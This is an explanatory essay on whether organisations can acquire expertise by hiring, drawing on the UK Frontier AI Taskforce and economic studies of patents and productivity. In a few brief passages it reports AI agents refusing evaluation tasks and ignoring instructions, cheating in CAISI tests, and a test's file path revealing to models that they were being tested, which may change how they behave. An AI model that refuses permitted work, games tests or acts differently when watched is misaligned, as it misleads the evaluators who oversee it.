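# Learning by hiring: can an organisation recruit expertise instead of building it?

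## What does it mean to acquire knowledge by hiring?

Learning-by-hiring means acquiring another organisation's knowledge by employing people who worked there. A chipmaker tries this when it recruits a rival's engineers, as does a hospital when it recruits a surgeon who learned an operation elsewhere. The appeal is speed, because a new employee might bring knowledge that took another organisation years to develop. Economists and management scholars have spent four decades measuring, mostly in private firms, how much knowledge transfers this way. AI companies that set up safety teams late now face the same question, as do governments that want to test the most capable AI models but have never built one.

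In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher in frontier AI, the field of the most capable models. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years of experience and had paused a PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit in the department that evaluated the risks of such models, then began to hire. Eleven weeks into its work, its *First progress report* (2023) put the research team's collective experience at over 50 years. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that "if this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI", the team had raised it by an order of magnitude. Seven weeks later the Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023) put the figure at 150 years. Hogarth no longer qualified the metric, and described total years of experience as the number by which the Taskforce held itself accountable.

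A sum like this counts the time people spent working elsewhere before they arrived, at DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, and several nonprofit and university groups. The measure is easy to compute and hard to inflate without hiring somebody. But ten people with five years each give the same total as fifty people with one, and Hogarth did not define what qualified as a year. The sum also doesn't show whether the recruits had ever worked together, or whether anyone already in the department knew more as a result. And it leaves out the computing power and access to the companies' models that the Taskforce had to arrange before its recruits could do much of what they knew how to do.

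### Four terms

**Learning-by-doing** is the improvement that comes from repeating a task and accumulating experience of it. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, took their purest example from aircraft factories of the 1930s and the Second World War, where the labour cost of an airframe fell with the number already built:

Cₙ = C₁ · n⁻ᵃ

Here C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is that of the nth, and a is a constant that determines how fast the cost falls. If a is 0.32, every doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by about a fifth, so the eighth airframe takes roughly half the labour of the first. Jovanovic (1995) put the gains from experience at from a few per cent in some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as airframe assembly. Jovanovic also warned that much of what looks like learning-by-doing is the return on costly early investments, such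 as training the workforce.

Levitt and March's review reports that, in most studies, a factory's cumulative output explained more of the saving than the growing experience of its individual workers. Some of what the factory learned therefore seems to be built into its tools, layout and division of labour, and a competitor cannot acquire that knowledge by hiring the factory's workers.

Testing AI models offers a modern example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took over the Taskforce's work, ran agents based on nine models through 71 hacking exercises, in 6,390 attempts. An agent here is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. The pass rates showed how often the agents failed but not why. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes what the staff found when they analysed the transcripts. One agent had refused the task in 10% of its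 attempts, and another had set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, despite an instruction to call one every turn. A tester who has been through this once will check for refusals before declaring a model incapable. Staff at AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise drew lessons from finding and fixing cases of cheating in their own tests, as they recount in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Both cases illustrate the mechanism, but neither provides a measured learning curve like the one for airframes.

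Repetition alone may not be enough for people to learn. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1962 that people learn from solving new problems rather than repeating old ones. AI testers have plenty of new problems, since each new model brings some.

**Tacit knowledge** is know-how that people use but cannot fully write down. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". Much of the know-how involved in training language models goes unreported. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models, criticises research reports for showing only what worked and leaving out the late-night debugging, the sudden spikes in a model's error rate, and the subtle bug in the code that splits the work across chips. Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training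 World-Class LLMs*, adds that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

Much of this knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, and Hugging Face's team set about recording some of it. Elicitation is a better example of tacit knowledge. It means getting the best performance a model is capable of through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and doing it well can improve results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls it "part science, part craft" and notes that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. AISI put what it could into a checklist and left the more intuitive parts to norms that a working group keeps revising.

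Some tacit knowledge can be written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that language models can infer some of the know-how behind experts' decisions, put it into words and help pass it to novices. Where that works, an organisation may be able to get from written explanations the know-how it once had to hire for.

**Routines** are ways of working that a group shares and repeats, and that can outlast any one member. Levitt and March include rules, procedures, conventions and technologies, along with the beliefs that support them. AISI's elicitation checklist is a routine, and so is its researchers' accompanying practice of reporting both failed and successful experiments in a common format so that colleagues do not repeat them.

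Simon (1989), in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning*, showed with a thought experiment how a routine can survive its members. Take two groups of five people who must pool information to solve a problem. In one group everybody communicates through a single coordinator, like spokes on a wheel. In the other they sit in a circle, and each communicates only with the two neighbours. Once both groups have practised, open all the channels, so that anyone may talk to anyone. Under time pressure each group will probably stick to its habit. Now swap one member of each group, let them work for a while, swap another pair, and continue until the groups have exchanged all their people. Simon's prediction was that the wheel would still be a wheel and the circle a circle. (Simon believed that somebody had run this experiment but could not find the reference.)

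If the prediction is right, a hiring organisation's own good routines can survive turnover, but a lone recruit will not bring over the source firm's routine. Someone who moves from a circle to a wheel will soon be working as a spoke. But Levitt and March list the movement of personnel among the ways routines spread, so whether recruits bring a routine with them presumably depends on how many people move, how senior they are, and how settled the new organisation is.

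**Absorptive capacity** is an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term in *Absorptive Capacity* and argued that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows. As an example, they note that students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

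AI testing provides another example of this. AgentHarm is a set of tests for whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. Its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which a model could infer that it was being tested. The file path was in the records, but researchers noticed it only later, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). A reader would have to know that models may behave differently under test to see why it mattered. Dubois and colleagues, who work at AISI, CAISI and several research groups, therefore advise analysts to learn how a test's scoring, tools, limits and prompts were set up before they interpret its logs.

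Cohen and Levinthal argue that an organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities. One expert may follow everything that happens outside the organisation, but can pass it on only to colleagues with enough background to understand it. They thought a firm could buy this capacity by hiring only to a limited extent, because it needs people who are competent in the field and also know the firm's particular needs, procedures and contacts, which they can learn only by working there. In June 2023 the Taskforce's department had one person with the technical competence and many who knew how the department worked. Hogarth brought in a director from Downing Street, Ollie Ilott, to lead the civil service team alongside the researchers.

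### Growing expertise or recruiting it

According to Simon, an organisation learns only when its members learn or when it takes in new members who know something it did not. The second way is possible because knowledge is hard to contain. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why information is difficult to sell. A buyer cannot judge its value until he has it, and by then he has acquired it without paying. Arrow also noted that "mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information." He argued that property rights can prevent this only in part, because it is enormously difficult to define one item of information and distinguish it from similar ones. An engineer who changes jobs can leave every document behind and still know which approaches failed.

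Arrow was writing about information that is often very easy to pass on. Tacit knowledge is much harder to transfer, and routines belong to groups. So Arrow's remark explains why firms worry about losing employees, but it doesn't show how much their competitors gain.

Time is usually the most important consideration for an organisation choosing between hiring experts and training them. Simon, summarising research on expertise, wrote that nobody becomes world-class in a professional field in less than ten years of full-time effort. Few jobs need world-class people throughout, but when the Taskforce first reported, it was eight weeks from an international summit where it was to present research, which was too little time to train the people it needed. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, trace the general argument for hiring to the economist Edith Penrose, who in 1959 described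 recruitment as a way for firms to overcome the limits on growth they face when they rely on resources they have developed themselves. However, hiring saves less time than the hiring date suggests. Cohen and Levinthal cite a 1982 study by Lee and Allen, who found considerable delays before new technical staff became integrated, especially in product and process development.

An organisation that develops its own experts pays for their training and their early mistakes, while one that recruits them pays the market price, which Hogarth said had "ballooned" in AI. He said the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced was persuading leading researchers to join the government, and admitted that it could not compete on pay, only on mission. The leading companies also attracted researchers with prestige and the chance to learn, and a new government unit could hardly match either at the start.

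The least obvious consideration is control. Singh and Agrawal point out that an employee who alone holds an important piece of knowledge gains bargaining power, especially with other offers in hand, and may capture much of the benefit. Home-grown experts can leave too, so this is a difference of degree. Simon noted separately that recruits bring the values and habits of wherever they trained. This suits an organisation that wants to work as its neighbours do, but one that wants to work differently has to re-educate every new arrival. Hogarth said the Taskforce existed because otherwise "we risk AI companies marking their own homework", but some of the people it needed had learned their trade in those companies.

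An organisation can also combine several routes. By the end of October 2023, the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, two people from one of them were due to join on secondment, and its research director kept a post at Oxford. Arrangements like these give an organisation expertise for a while, but, as with ordinary hiring, it may not keep any of that expertise afterwards.

### What "hiring works" can mean

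People who say that hiring works may mean any of three results, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Acquiring knowledge by hiring may mean that the recruit performs well in the new job. A researcher can check this by comparing the recruit's output before and after the move. For an urgent task, good performance may be all the employer wants, but it can happen without anyone else in the organisation learning anything. When inventors keep building on their own earlier inventions at a new firm, Singh and Agrawal call it "hiring-to-exploit-ideas" and distinguish it from learning-by-hiring.

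Acquiring knowledge by hiring may also mean that existing staff learn from the recruit. To test for this, the researcher has to look at what colleagues do that they did not do before, rather than at the recruit's own output. This standard is more demanding, and absorptive capacity matters most for it, because colleagues need enough background to understand the recruit. It is also an odd standard to apply in the first months of a unit that starts with almost nobody. The Taskforce's early recruits had one frontier AI colleague to teach, although they could learn from each other and later arrivals could learn from them.

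Or they may mean that the organisation keeps the ability after the recruit leaves. Simon called turnover "a great enemy of long-term organizational memory", because most of that memory is in people's heads and only a little is on paper or in computers. Retention can only be tested when the recruit leaves, which may take years. Teaching colleagues helps, though they may leave too. Routines and tools can also preserve an ability. For example, after writing hundreds of question-and-answer items for testing models, AISI staff turned the experience into a five-step method that a newcomer can follow. But staff can keep following such a method without having learned much. If none of them could have designed it, they will struggle to adapt it when the models change.

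The Taskforce's total of 150 years of experience does not show which of these results occurred. The total rises on the day a recruit starts work, before that person has tested a model or taught anyone. When a researcher with five years of experience resigns, it falls by five, even if ten colleagues have learned the job from that researcher and the tests still run.

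## Does a firm's knowledge travel with the engineers who leave it?

Researchers have used patents to study whether recruits bring their old employers' knowledge with them. Each patent names its inventors and the firm that owns it, and cites earlier patents on related inventions. If an engineer is named on firm A's patents in 1984 and on firm B's in 1988, the engineer probably changed employers in between. If B's later patents cite A's more often than expected for B's line of work, B has probably used something the engineer learned at A.

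### Following knowledge through patents

Identifying engineers who moved takes care because patent records give little more than an inventor's name and place of residence. In *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who left the United States for Korea and Taiwan. They matched names across two decades of chip patents, found 78 probable movers, and kept 28 after checking each record.

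Patent citations are easy to count, but firms in the same field cite one another even when no engineer has moved between them, so researchers have to estimate how many citations there would have been without the move. Song and colleagues matched each patent that an engineer cited after moving with a control, a patent of about the same date and technology that the engineer had not cited. If the engineer's old firm owns more of the cited patents than of the controls, the shared field alone can't explain the difference.

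A citation is still an imperfect sign that knowledge has moved. American law requires applicants to disclose any relevant earlier work they know of, but a patent examiner compiles the final list and may add patents that the inventor never read. Firms also cite patents to distinguish their own inventions or to protect themselves from lawsuits. Examiners' additions may do little harm here, since they presumably don't depend much on who has changed jobs and so mostly add random noise, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

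Familiarity is a more serious problem, because recruits know their old employer's patents and may cite them more readily even when the ideas contributed little. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that chip firms which lost employees became more likely to cite the firms that had hired them. The employees had taken their knowledge to the hiring firms, so these citations probably came from former colleagues staying in touch, or from the old employer tracking where its people had gone. Some of the citations that hiring firms make to source firms may have similar origins.

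Patents also don't record which experiments failed or how a team keeps a production line running, and they show that an engineer has moved only if the engineer patents at both employers. If tacit knowledge moves with people more readily than written knowledge does, citations will understate what a recruit brings. They could equally overstate it if the patented idea moves but the know-how needed to make it work stays with the old team.

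### Why knowledge stays in Silicon Valley

Economists had known since the early 1990s that patents disproportionately cite other patents from nearby. Almeida and Kogut looked for the reason in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999) by studying important semiconductor inventions and the careers of engineers who held major patents. They found that knowledge was local only in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley, and that engineers in those regions often changed employers but seldom left the area. After a chip firm hired an engineer, it also cited that engineer's earlier patents more often than the firm's technology would have predicted.

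This suggests that ideas stay in a region because the people who have them stay. If so, an engineer who moves a long way should take knowledge along just as well as one who moves across the street. Rosenkopf and Almeida (2003) tested this in *Overcoming Local Search Through Alliances and Mobility*, and also compared hiring with alliances, which are formal agreements between firms to design, make or license products together.

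The researchers took 74 chip start-ups founded in the 1980s and paired each with every other chip firm in their data, which gave 13,986 pairs. They found 121 moves by inventors to the start-ups between 1980 and 1989, and identified 160 alliances by going through more than 520 issues of a trade weekly. Then they counted how often each start-up's patents from 1990 to 1995 cited those of the other firm in the pair.

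More than nine pairs in ten had no citations at all, while one had 63. Ordinary regression copes badly with counts as lopsided as these, so Rosenkopf and Almeida used negative binomial regression, which suits them. In simplified form, their model was:

ln(expected citations) = b₀ + b₁ · moves + b₂ · alliances + controls

Each additional move therefore multiplies the expected number of citations by e to the power of b₁. The controls included the start-up's size and age, the number of patents each firm held, how often start-ups in general cited the other firm, whether the two shared a region, and how much their technologies differed. The estimate for b₁ was 0.36, so each engineer's move was associated with about 43% more citations. The estimate for alliances was 0.13, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An alliance can succeed without transferring knowledge, because partners sometimes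 form one so that each can specialise without having to learn what the other knows.

Geographic distance between the firms made no detectable difference to the effect of a move, as one would expect if people carry the knowledge, but technological distance did. Rosenkopf and Almeida measured technological distance from 0, for two firms that patented in the same classes in the same proportions, to 1.4, for two firms that each patented in a single, different class. Their full estimates imply that a move between firms at the average distance, 0.72, was associated with a little more than twice as many citations as no move. Below a distance of about 0.37, a move was associated with fewer citations than no move.

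Hiring a close rival's engineer is unlikely to reduce what a firm knows about the rival. Rosenkopf and Almeida attribute the missing citations to firms and recruits being careful about what they patent when the old employer might sue over a confidentiality agreement. If so, the knowledge may well have moved without being cited. Close rivals also have other ways to learn about each other's work, so one more engineer may add little.

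The researchers tried to gauge two weaknesses in the study. First, patent records miss many moves, so the researchers added random, fictitious moves to the data to see how much error would undermine the result. The result held with four fictitious moves for every real one but became weak with nine. Second, a start-up may have been citing a firm before it hired anyone from there. The researchers checked five start-ups and found one possible case. A firm may also hire an engineer because it was already moving into that engineer's field. Singh and Agrawal found that, for reasons like this, simple comparisons between firms overstate the effect of hiring.

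### When a recruit's knowledge gets used

Some firms that hire an engineer build on the technology of the engineer's former employer, while others carry on as before. To study this difference, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, also used negative binomial regressions, on the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to firms in other countries. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past technology, when the recruit's expertise was distant from the firm's, and when the recruit worked outside the firm's core areas. Transfer was about equally likely with domestic and international moves, consistent with Rosenkopf and Almeida's result for regions.

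Path dependence is a firm's tie to its own past. Song and colleagues measured it by how often a firm's patents cited its own earlier ones. Firms usually begin a new search from the results of the last, and after years of this, their research lines, equipment and managers all favour the next step along the same path. A recruit who proposes another direction has to compete with all of that. *When do firms learn by hiring* (2026), a simulation study, points to a similar mechanism. Simulated firms absorbed new knowledge more slowly when the pieces of their existing knowledge fitted closely together. Strong resistance to new knowledge could arise simply from the way individuals and the organisation learned from each other.

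Distant expertise should matter because it is less likely to duplicate what the firm has. A memory-chip maker that hires another memory-chip engineer gets someone whose knowledge overlaps with that of dozens of colleagues. A specialist in a different kind of chip may be the firm's only source on the subject. Recruits already understand their own field and can build on it at the new firm, which raises the citation count even if nobody else there could do the same work. This would reconcile the finding with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that organisations absorb best what is related to what they already know. The legal caution that Rosenkopf and Almeida described would also contribute to the finding, by reducing citations when a recruit comes from a close competitor.

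Palomeras and Melero (2010), in *Markets for Inventors*, report that Song and colleagues suggested treating a technology as core if it made up at least 10% of a firm's patents. A firm has most of its staff and its most settled procedures in these areas, so a recruit joins work whose direction others have largely decided. A recruit to a side project has fewer people to persuade, but the advantage may partly be that the recruit's knowledge is used sooner there. *The diffusion of recruit knowledge and core technological change in organizations* (2023) sets out a model in which some of the gain comes only after recruitment, as existing staff learn what the recruit knows. The model predicts that experienced recruits are more likely to change the core itself, and the paper tests it on patents that American biotechnology firms obtained between 1970 and 2017. A study that looks only at a recruit's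 first few patents could miss such a change.

Song and colleagues concluded that hiring works better for exploring unfamiliar technology than for reinforcing what a firm already does well. These findings are associations, however, and firms choose both the recruit and the job. A company that hires a specialist in an unfamiliar field for a new project has usually decided to enter that field, and it might have started citing the field's leading firms regardless of whom it hired. The results are better evidence of where firms use recruits' knowledge than of what would happen if a firm with settled habits gave its next recruit a side project.

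### Which inventors get hired away

Employers choose whom to recruit from a rival's laboratory, so the people they hire may differ from those who stay. Palomeras and Melero examined this at IBM, a useful case because it had long avoided firing people, so those who left had probably chosen to. Using patents granted between 1970 and 1999, they followed 1,264 IBM inventors, of whom 147 (12%) later patented at another firm.

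A typical inventor had about a 1.8% chance of leaving between one patent and the next. Palomeras and Melero estimate that doubling the average number of citations to an inventor's patents, a common measure of quality, raised that chance by about 0.9 of a percentage point, or about half. Doubling the average number of co-inventors lowered it by about 0.7 of a point. They argue that an inventor who works closely with many others holds only part of the relevant knowledge, so a new employer can't use it fully without hiring the others too.

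Inventors who specialised in IBM's core technologies were also less likely to leave, at least in fields where IBM held a small share of all patents. In fields that IBM dominated, Palomeras and Melero found that these inventors were not significantly more likely to leave, although they had expected them to be, since outsiders would have few other sources for that knowledge. They suggest that core knowledge is so closely tied to a firm's procedures that one person can't take much of it elsewhere.

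These results fit the idea that firms hire the people they can learn most from. But a highly cited patent also makes its inventor more visible, so employers may just be hiring talent they can easily identify. Visibility could also explain the finding on co-inventors, because outsiders can't easily tell who deserves credit for a patent with eight names on it. The core-area result is harder to explain by visibility.

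Inventors were also more likely to leave IBM if its own later patents had made less use of their work. So a recruit may bring good ideas that the source firm chose not to pursue, and the hiring firm would then learn less about the source firm's main business than the recruit's reputation might suggest.

### Does the hiring firm produce more?

Patent citation studies can't show whether hiring makes a firm more money, because a firm can cite a rival's patents for years without earning more. They also leave out most firms, which have no patents. Danish registers allow a broader test because they link almost every worker to an employer each year, and researchers can combine them with company accounts.

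Parrotta and Pozzoli (2012), in *The Effect of Learning by Hiring on Productivity*, used these records for 1995 to 2005. They looked for recruits who were likely to be bringing something the new employer wanted. Such a recruit had a degree or a vocational or technical qualification, came from a firm that was not shrinking, and had been out of work for less than three months. The new job also had to pay at least 5% more than the old one, and more than the hiring firm's average wage. They then estimated a production function, an equation that relates what a firm produces to what it uses:

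ln Y = c + α ln L + β ln K + γR + δX + u

Y is value added (sales minus the cost of materials), L the number of workers, K the capital stock and R the number of such recruits. X covers the make-up of the workforce, such as the shares of managers and graduates, and u is everything else that affects productivity. L already includes the recruits, so γ measures how much more they add than an ordinary extra worker. Parrotta and Pozzoli estimate that γ is between 0.01 and 0.02, so one more recruit was associated with 1% to 2% more value added. That is roughly $7,000 to $14,000 a year for the average firm and $2,000 to $4,000 for the median firm.

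The obvious objection is that improving firms hire better people. A company that has just won a large contract can afford to recruit from competitors, and a simple comparison would credit the recruits with the contract. Parrotta and Pozzoli's method tries to remove this effect by inferring from a firm's purchases what its managers knew:

- A firm that is doing unexpectedly well buys more materials. If two firms have the same workers, capital and recruits but one buys more, the method treats that one as more productive.
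- Part of this year's productivity is predictable from last year's. The remainder is a surprise.
- The method then chooses γ so that this year's surprise is unrelated to last year's hiring, since managers could not have hired in response to something that had not yet happened.

This deals with the unexpected contract, but not fully with managers who foresee an improvement well before it affects their purchases and start recruiting early. It also doesn't separate the old employer's knowledge from the recruit's own talent. Parrotta and Pozzoli found that the effect remained when they dropped the wage conditions, and they took this as evidence that highly paid, highly productive individuals were not the whole explanation. Still, a recruit who is just unusually good at the job would also raise γ.

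Parrotta and Pozzoli found no sign that the recruits' old employers lost out. Had those firms lost as much as the new employers gained, Denmark as a whole would have been no better off. But the finding rests on the doubtful assumption that departures had nothing to do with how the old employer was doing. The new employers' gains were largest in finance and business services and not always detectable in construction and transport.

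For firms with patents, Parrotta and Pozzoli also tested whether the similarity between a recruit's old and new employers mattered. They compared the firms' patent applications across eight broad fields, scoring a pair 1 if the mix was the same and 0 if they had no field in common. Weighting recruits by similarity explained productivity slightly better than a plain count, and they found no support for weighting by distance. They note that this contradicts Rosenkopf and Almeida as well as Song and colleagues.

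The findings may contradict each other less than they seem to. One of the eight fields in the Danish study is "electricity", so two chip makers that Rosenkopf and Almeida would call distant could easily count as close there. Hiring from another part of the same industry might therefore fit both findings. The studies also measured different outcomes. Knowledge from a close competitor can be useful at once but leave few citations, whereas an idea from an unfamiliar field may appear in patents long before it earns any money.

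Parrotta and Pozzoli summarise two other Nordic studies that give some further support. Kaiser, Kongsted and Rønde (2008), in *Labor Mobility and Patenting Activity*, linked the Danish registers to applications at the European Patent Office. Research workers who had changed employers contributed more to a firm's patenting than those who had stayed, and more still if they came from a firm that held patents. That second result slightly weakens the objection about improving firms, because a general upswing would not by itself make recruits from patent-holding firms more valuable than other recruits. But an improving firm may also find it easier to attract people from inventive employers, and those people may have been better inventors to begin with.

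Maliranta, Mohnen and Rouvinen (2010) found that Finnish firms tended to become more productive and more profitable after hiring people who had left research jobs for work outside research. They concluded that such recruits bring knowledge that a firm can copy and use without much research of its own.

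## Does the organisation learn, or only employ someone who knows?

Productivity figures can't show whether a firm learned from its recruits or just employed people who were good at the job. Patents allow a rough test. When a firm's new patent cites a recruit's old one, a researcher can check whether the recruit also helped invent the new one.

Simon warned against describing an organisation as "knowing" or "learning" something. He thought it was usually important to specify who has learned it and where the organisation keeps it. Singh and Agrawal quote this warning and set out to measure how much of a firm's apparent learning-by-hiring was the work of the recruits themselves.

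### Comparing patents before and after a move

They first had to establish how much difference hiring made, and they had two reasons to think earlier studies had overstated it. Good inventors attract both citations and job offers, so a firm might have cited a patent just as often without hiring its inventor. And, as with the chip start-ups, a firm may already have been moving into the recruit's field. Both are selection bias, because firms choose whom they hire, so recruits' patents differ from other patents before anyone changes jobs.

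Singh and Agrawal took US patents with a single inventor, applied for between 1981 and 1990, and kept those whose inventor moved to another firm three to ten years later. They dropped moves they could not date to within four years, which left 3,976 patents. They matched each with a control patent from the same year and technology class, also with a single inventor, who showed no sign of moving for 12 years. The control had to come from a different firm from the one the recruit had left, because a recruit probably knows the old firm's other patents and may lead the new employer to cite those as well. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in each of the 12 years after the application.

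Matching by technology class is crude, because two patents in the same class can differ greatly in quality or in how useful they are to a particular firm. So Singh and Agrawal used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. They took the change in citations to recruits' patents after the move and subtracted the change in citations to the controls over the same years. If a recruit's patent was always more useful to the hiring firm than its control, that advantage is present before and after the move, so it cancels out. A general shift in the firm's interests should raise citations to both patents, so it cancels out too.

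| Hiring firm's citations per patent per year | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | 0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | 0.0010 |
| Difference | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | **0.0246** |

The numbers are small because each covers one firm's citations to one patent in one year. For every hundred patents by future recruits, the hiring firms made 1.4 citations a year before the move and about four afterwards. The controls hardly changed, so the increase attributed to the move is 2.46 citations a year per hundred patents, or 0.0246 per patent.

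A researcher who looked only at the years after the move would have attributed the full 0.0335 to hiring, which is over a third too much. When Singh and Agrawal adjusted for firm, inventor and patent characteristics, the simple comparison overstated the effect by 42%. The percentage increases differ more, at 566% in one version of the simple comparison and 202% in their preferred estimate, partly because they use different baselines. The 566% compares recruits' patents with the controls, whereas the 202% compares them with their own citation rate before the move, when the hiring firms already cited them almost three times as often as the controls.

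The 202% comes from a regression, which in simplified form is:

citations = p + t + γ · after + β · (recruit × after) + u

Here p is a fixed level for each patent, t adjusts for the patent's age and the calendar year, and u is everything else. "After" is 1 in the years after the move and 0 before, and "recruit" is 1 for recruits' patents and 0 for controls. γ is the change that both kinds of patent share, and β is the extra change for recruits' patents. Singh and Agrawal estimated β at 0.0283, which is 202% of the earlier rate of 0.0140. In the version they published in 2011, the increase is 219%.

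Difference-in-differences works only if citations to both groups would have followed the same trend without the move. This looked doubtful at first, because the hiring firms had begun to cite recruits' patents more in the two years before the recruits arrived. Singh and Agrawal built a stricter sample, in which each control patent also had to be similar to the recruit's patent in its earlier citations, its inventor's experience and the time the patent office took to grant it. They found matches for 2,543 of the 3,976 patents. In this sample the early rise disappeared and the estimate of β hardly changed, at 0.0296.

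Even so, Singh and Agrawal don't claim to have proved that hiring causes the increase. They say only that it "facilitates" the use of an inventor's ideas. A firm might hire an inventor for one reason and start using the inventor's ideas for another. If both happened at the same time, their estimate would include an increase that the hire didn't cause. The result also covers only inventors whom firms chose to recruit. If firms first hire the people whose ideas they value most, the next person they hire will add less than the average recruit did. Singh and Agrawal suggest that later studies use moves made for unrelated reasons, such as a plant closure.

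### Who uses the recruit's ideas

To find out who was behind the increase, Singh and Agrawal excluded citations from patents on which the recruit was an inventor. This lowers the citation rate after the move from 0.0396 to 0.0250 but doesn't change the rate before it, when the recruit did not yet work at the hiring firm. The increase for recruits' patents is then 0.0110, or 0.0100 after subtracting the controls' 0.0010. On these figures, other people at the firm account for about 41% of the total increase of 0.0246, and the recruit for 59%.

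Singh and Agrawal nevertheless conclude that the recruit accounts for almost half rather than more than half. Most of the discrepancy comes from the choice of patents. They based their conclusion on the stricter sample, where simple averages already put other people's share at 56% (0.0167 of 0.0296). The regression lowers this only slightly, to 54% (0.0161 of 0.0296), leaving 46% for the recruit.

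The stricter sample excludes about a third of the recruits' patents, which the hiring firms had tended to cite more than the others before the move. The averages for the two samples imply that other people at the hiring firms cited the excluded patents about 0.034 times a year before the move and 0.031 times a year afterwards, so the entire increase in citations to these patents came from the recruits. Perhaps the existing staff had already learned what they wanted from these patents before the inventor arrived.

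The 202% and the "almost half" come from different samples, so they shouldn't be combined too literally. In the stricter sample, hiring firms had cited each of the recruits' patents only 0.0022 times a year on average before the move, so the increase would be more than 1,300%. The absolute increase of about 0.03 citations per patent per year is a better guide, since it was nearly the same in both samples.

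Singh and Agrawal also left out citations by people who had shared an earlier patent with the recruit. That reduced the increase to 0.0095, or 32% of the total. So about 46% of the extra citations came from patents the recruit worked on, 22% from past collaborators working without the recruit, and the rest from everybody else.

These shares may understate how much existing staff learned. A patent counts as the recruit's own work even if existing staff worked on it too, and they may have learned a good deal from doing so. Recruits who stopped inventing to manage or teach others don't appear in the data. The hiring firms also cited the control patents somewhat more after the move. Singh and Agrawal speculate that recruits may have improved the firm's absorptive capacity across the recruits' whole field, in which case the method subtracts some real learning along with the shift in the firm's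 interests. However, colleagues can cite a recruit's patent without being able to continue the work by themselves, so their citations don't prove that the organisation has acquired the skill.

If a recruit's knowledge gradually spreads through a firm, the recruit's share of the citations should fall. Singh and Agrawal expected it to fall quickly, and estimated the increase separately for each two-year period after the move. Their estimates imply the following shares:

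| Years after the move | Extra citations per patent per year | Recruit | Past collaborators, without the recruit | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.0378 | 48% | 8% | 44% |
| 3–4 | 0.0348 | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| 5–6 | 0.0326 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 7–8 | 0.0125 | 38% | 19% | 43% |
| 9–10 | 0.0157 | 17% | 29% | 55% |

Eight years after arriving, the recruits still accounted for more than a third of the extra use of their own ideas. The drop to 17% in the last period may not mean much, because the estimates for those years are imprecise.

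Over the first six years, past collaborators' share grew while everybody else's shrank. This is partly because a colleague who shares a patent with the recruit counts as a collaborator from then on. But it also fits the idea that people pick up a recruit's knowledge mainly by working with the recruit. Among people who had never worked with the recruit, extra citations of the old patents fell from 0.0165 a year to 0.0064. They should have risen, at least for the first few years, if the knowledge had spread widely through the firm.

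### Working with the recruit

In *Learning by hiring or hiring to avoid learning?*, Tzabbar, Silverman and Aharonson (2015) studied American biotechnology between 1973 and 1999, using yearly data on pairs of hiring and source firms. They found that hiring firms learned only what the recruit had personally developed, not the source firm's other knowledge, and that the recruit's direct involvement could account for this learning.

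Tzabbar (2016) explains in *Knowledge Stocks and Flows and Firm Technological Learning and Change* that hiring firms cited the source firm's patents far more if the recruit had worked on them. He describes this as "hiring in lieu of learning". Rosenkopf and Almeida found that chip start-ups cited a firm more after hiring its engineers, but this pattern suggests that many of those citations may have been engineers citing their own earlier inventions. If so, the start-ups would have learned little from them about the rest of the source firm's research.

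Tzabbar and colleagues found that existing staff learned from recruits only when they collaborated intensively. This is plausible, because someone who works on a project with a recruit sees which approaches the recruit rejects and how they deal with a failed experiment, and can ask why. Tzabbar and colleagues also stress trust and a culture of sharing knowledge, though these vary a lot between organisations.

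Other research also suggests that organisations learn more from recruits when existing staff work with them. *The diffusion of recruit knowledge and core technological change in organizations* reports that existing staff in American biotechnology firms resisted technological change. Recruits with long research experience could persuade them to adopt new methods, particularly when the two groups worked on projects together. The paper recommends pairing experienced recruits with long-serving staff. Li and Wang, in *Inter-Firm Inventor Collaboration and Path-Breaking Innovation*, followed inventors' careers after company mergers between 1976 and 2019. Teams that combined inventors from both companies produced more path-breaking patents than teams from either company alone. This collaboration also improved the buyer's ability to innovate more than simply hiring the other company's inventors did.

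Managers don't put teams together at random, however. They may create a joint team because a project already looks promising, and the staff who volunteer to work with a recruit are probably those most interested in the recruit's field. Some of them might have learned the same things without the recruit. So although learning and collaboration go together in these studies, reluctant staff assigned to a recruit's project may learn less than the results suggest.

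### Does the staff need to learn?

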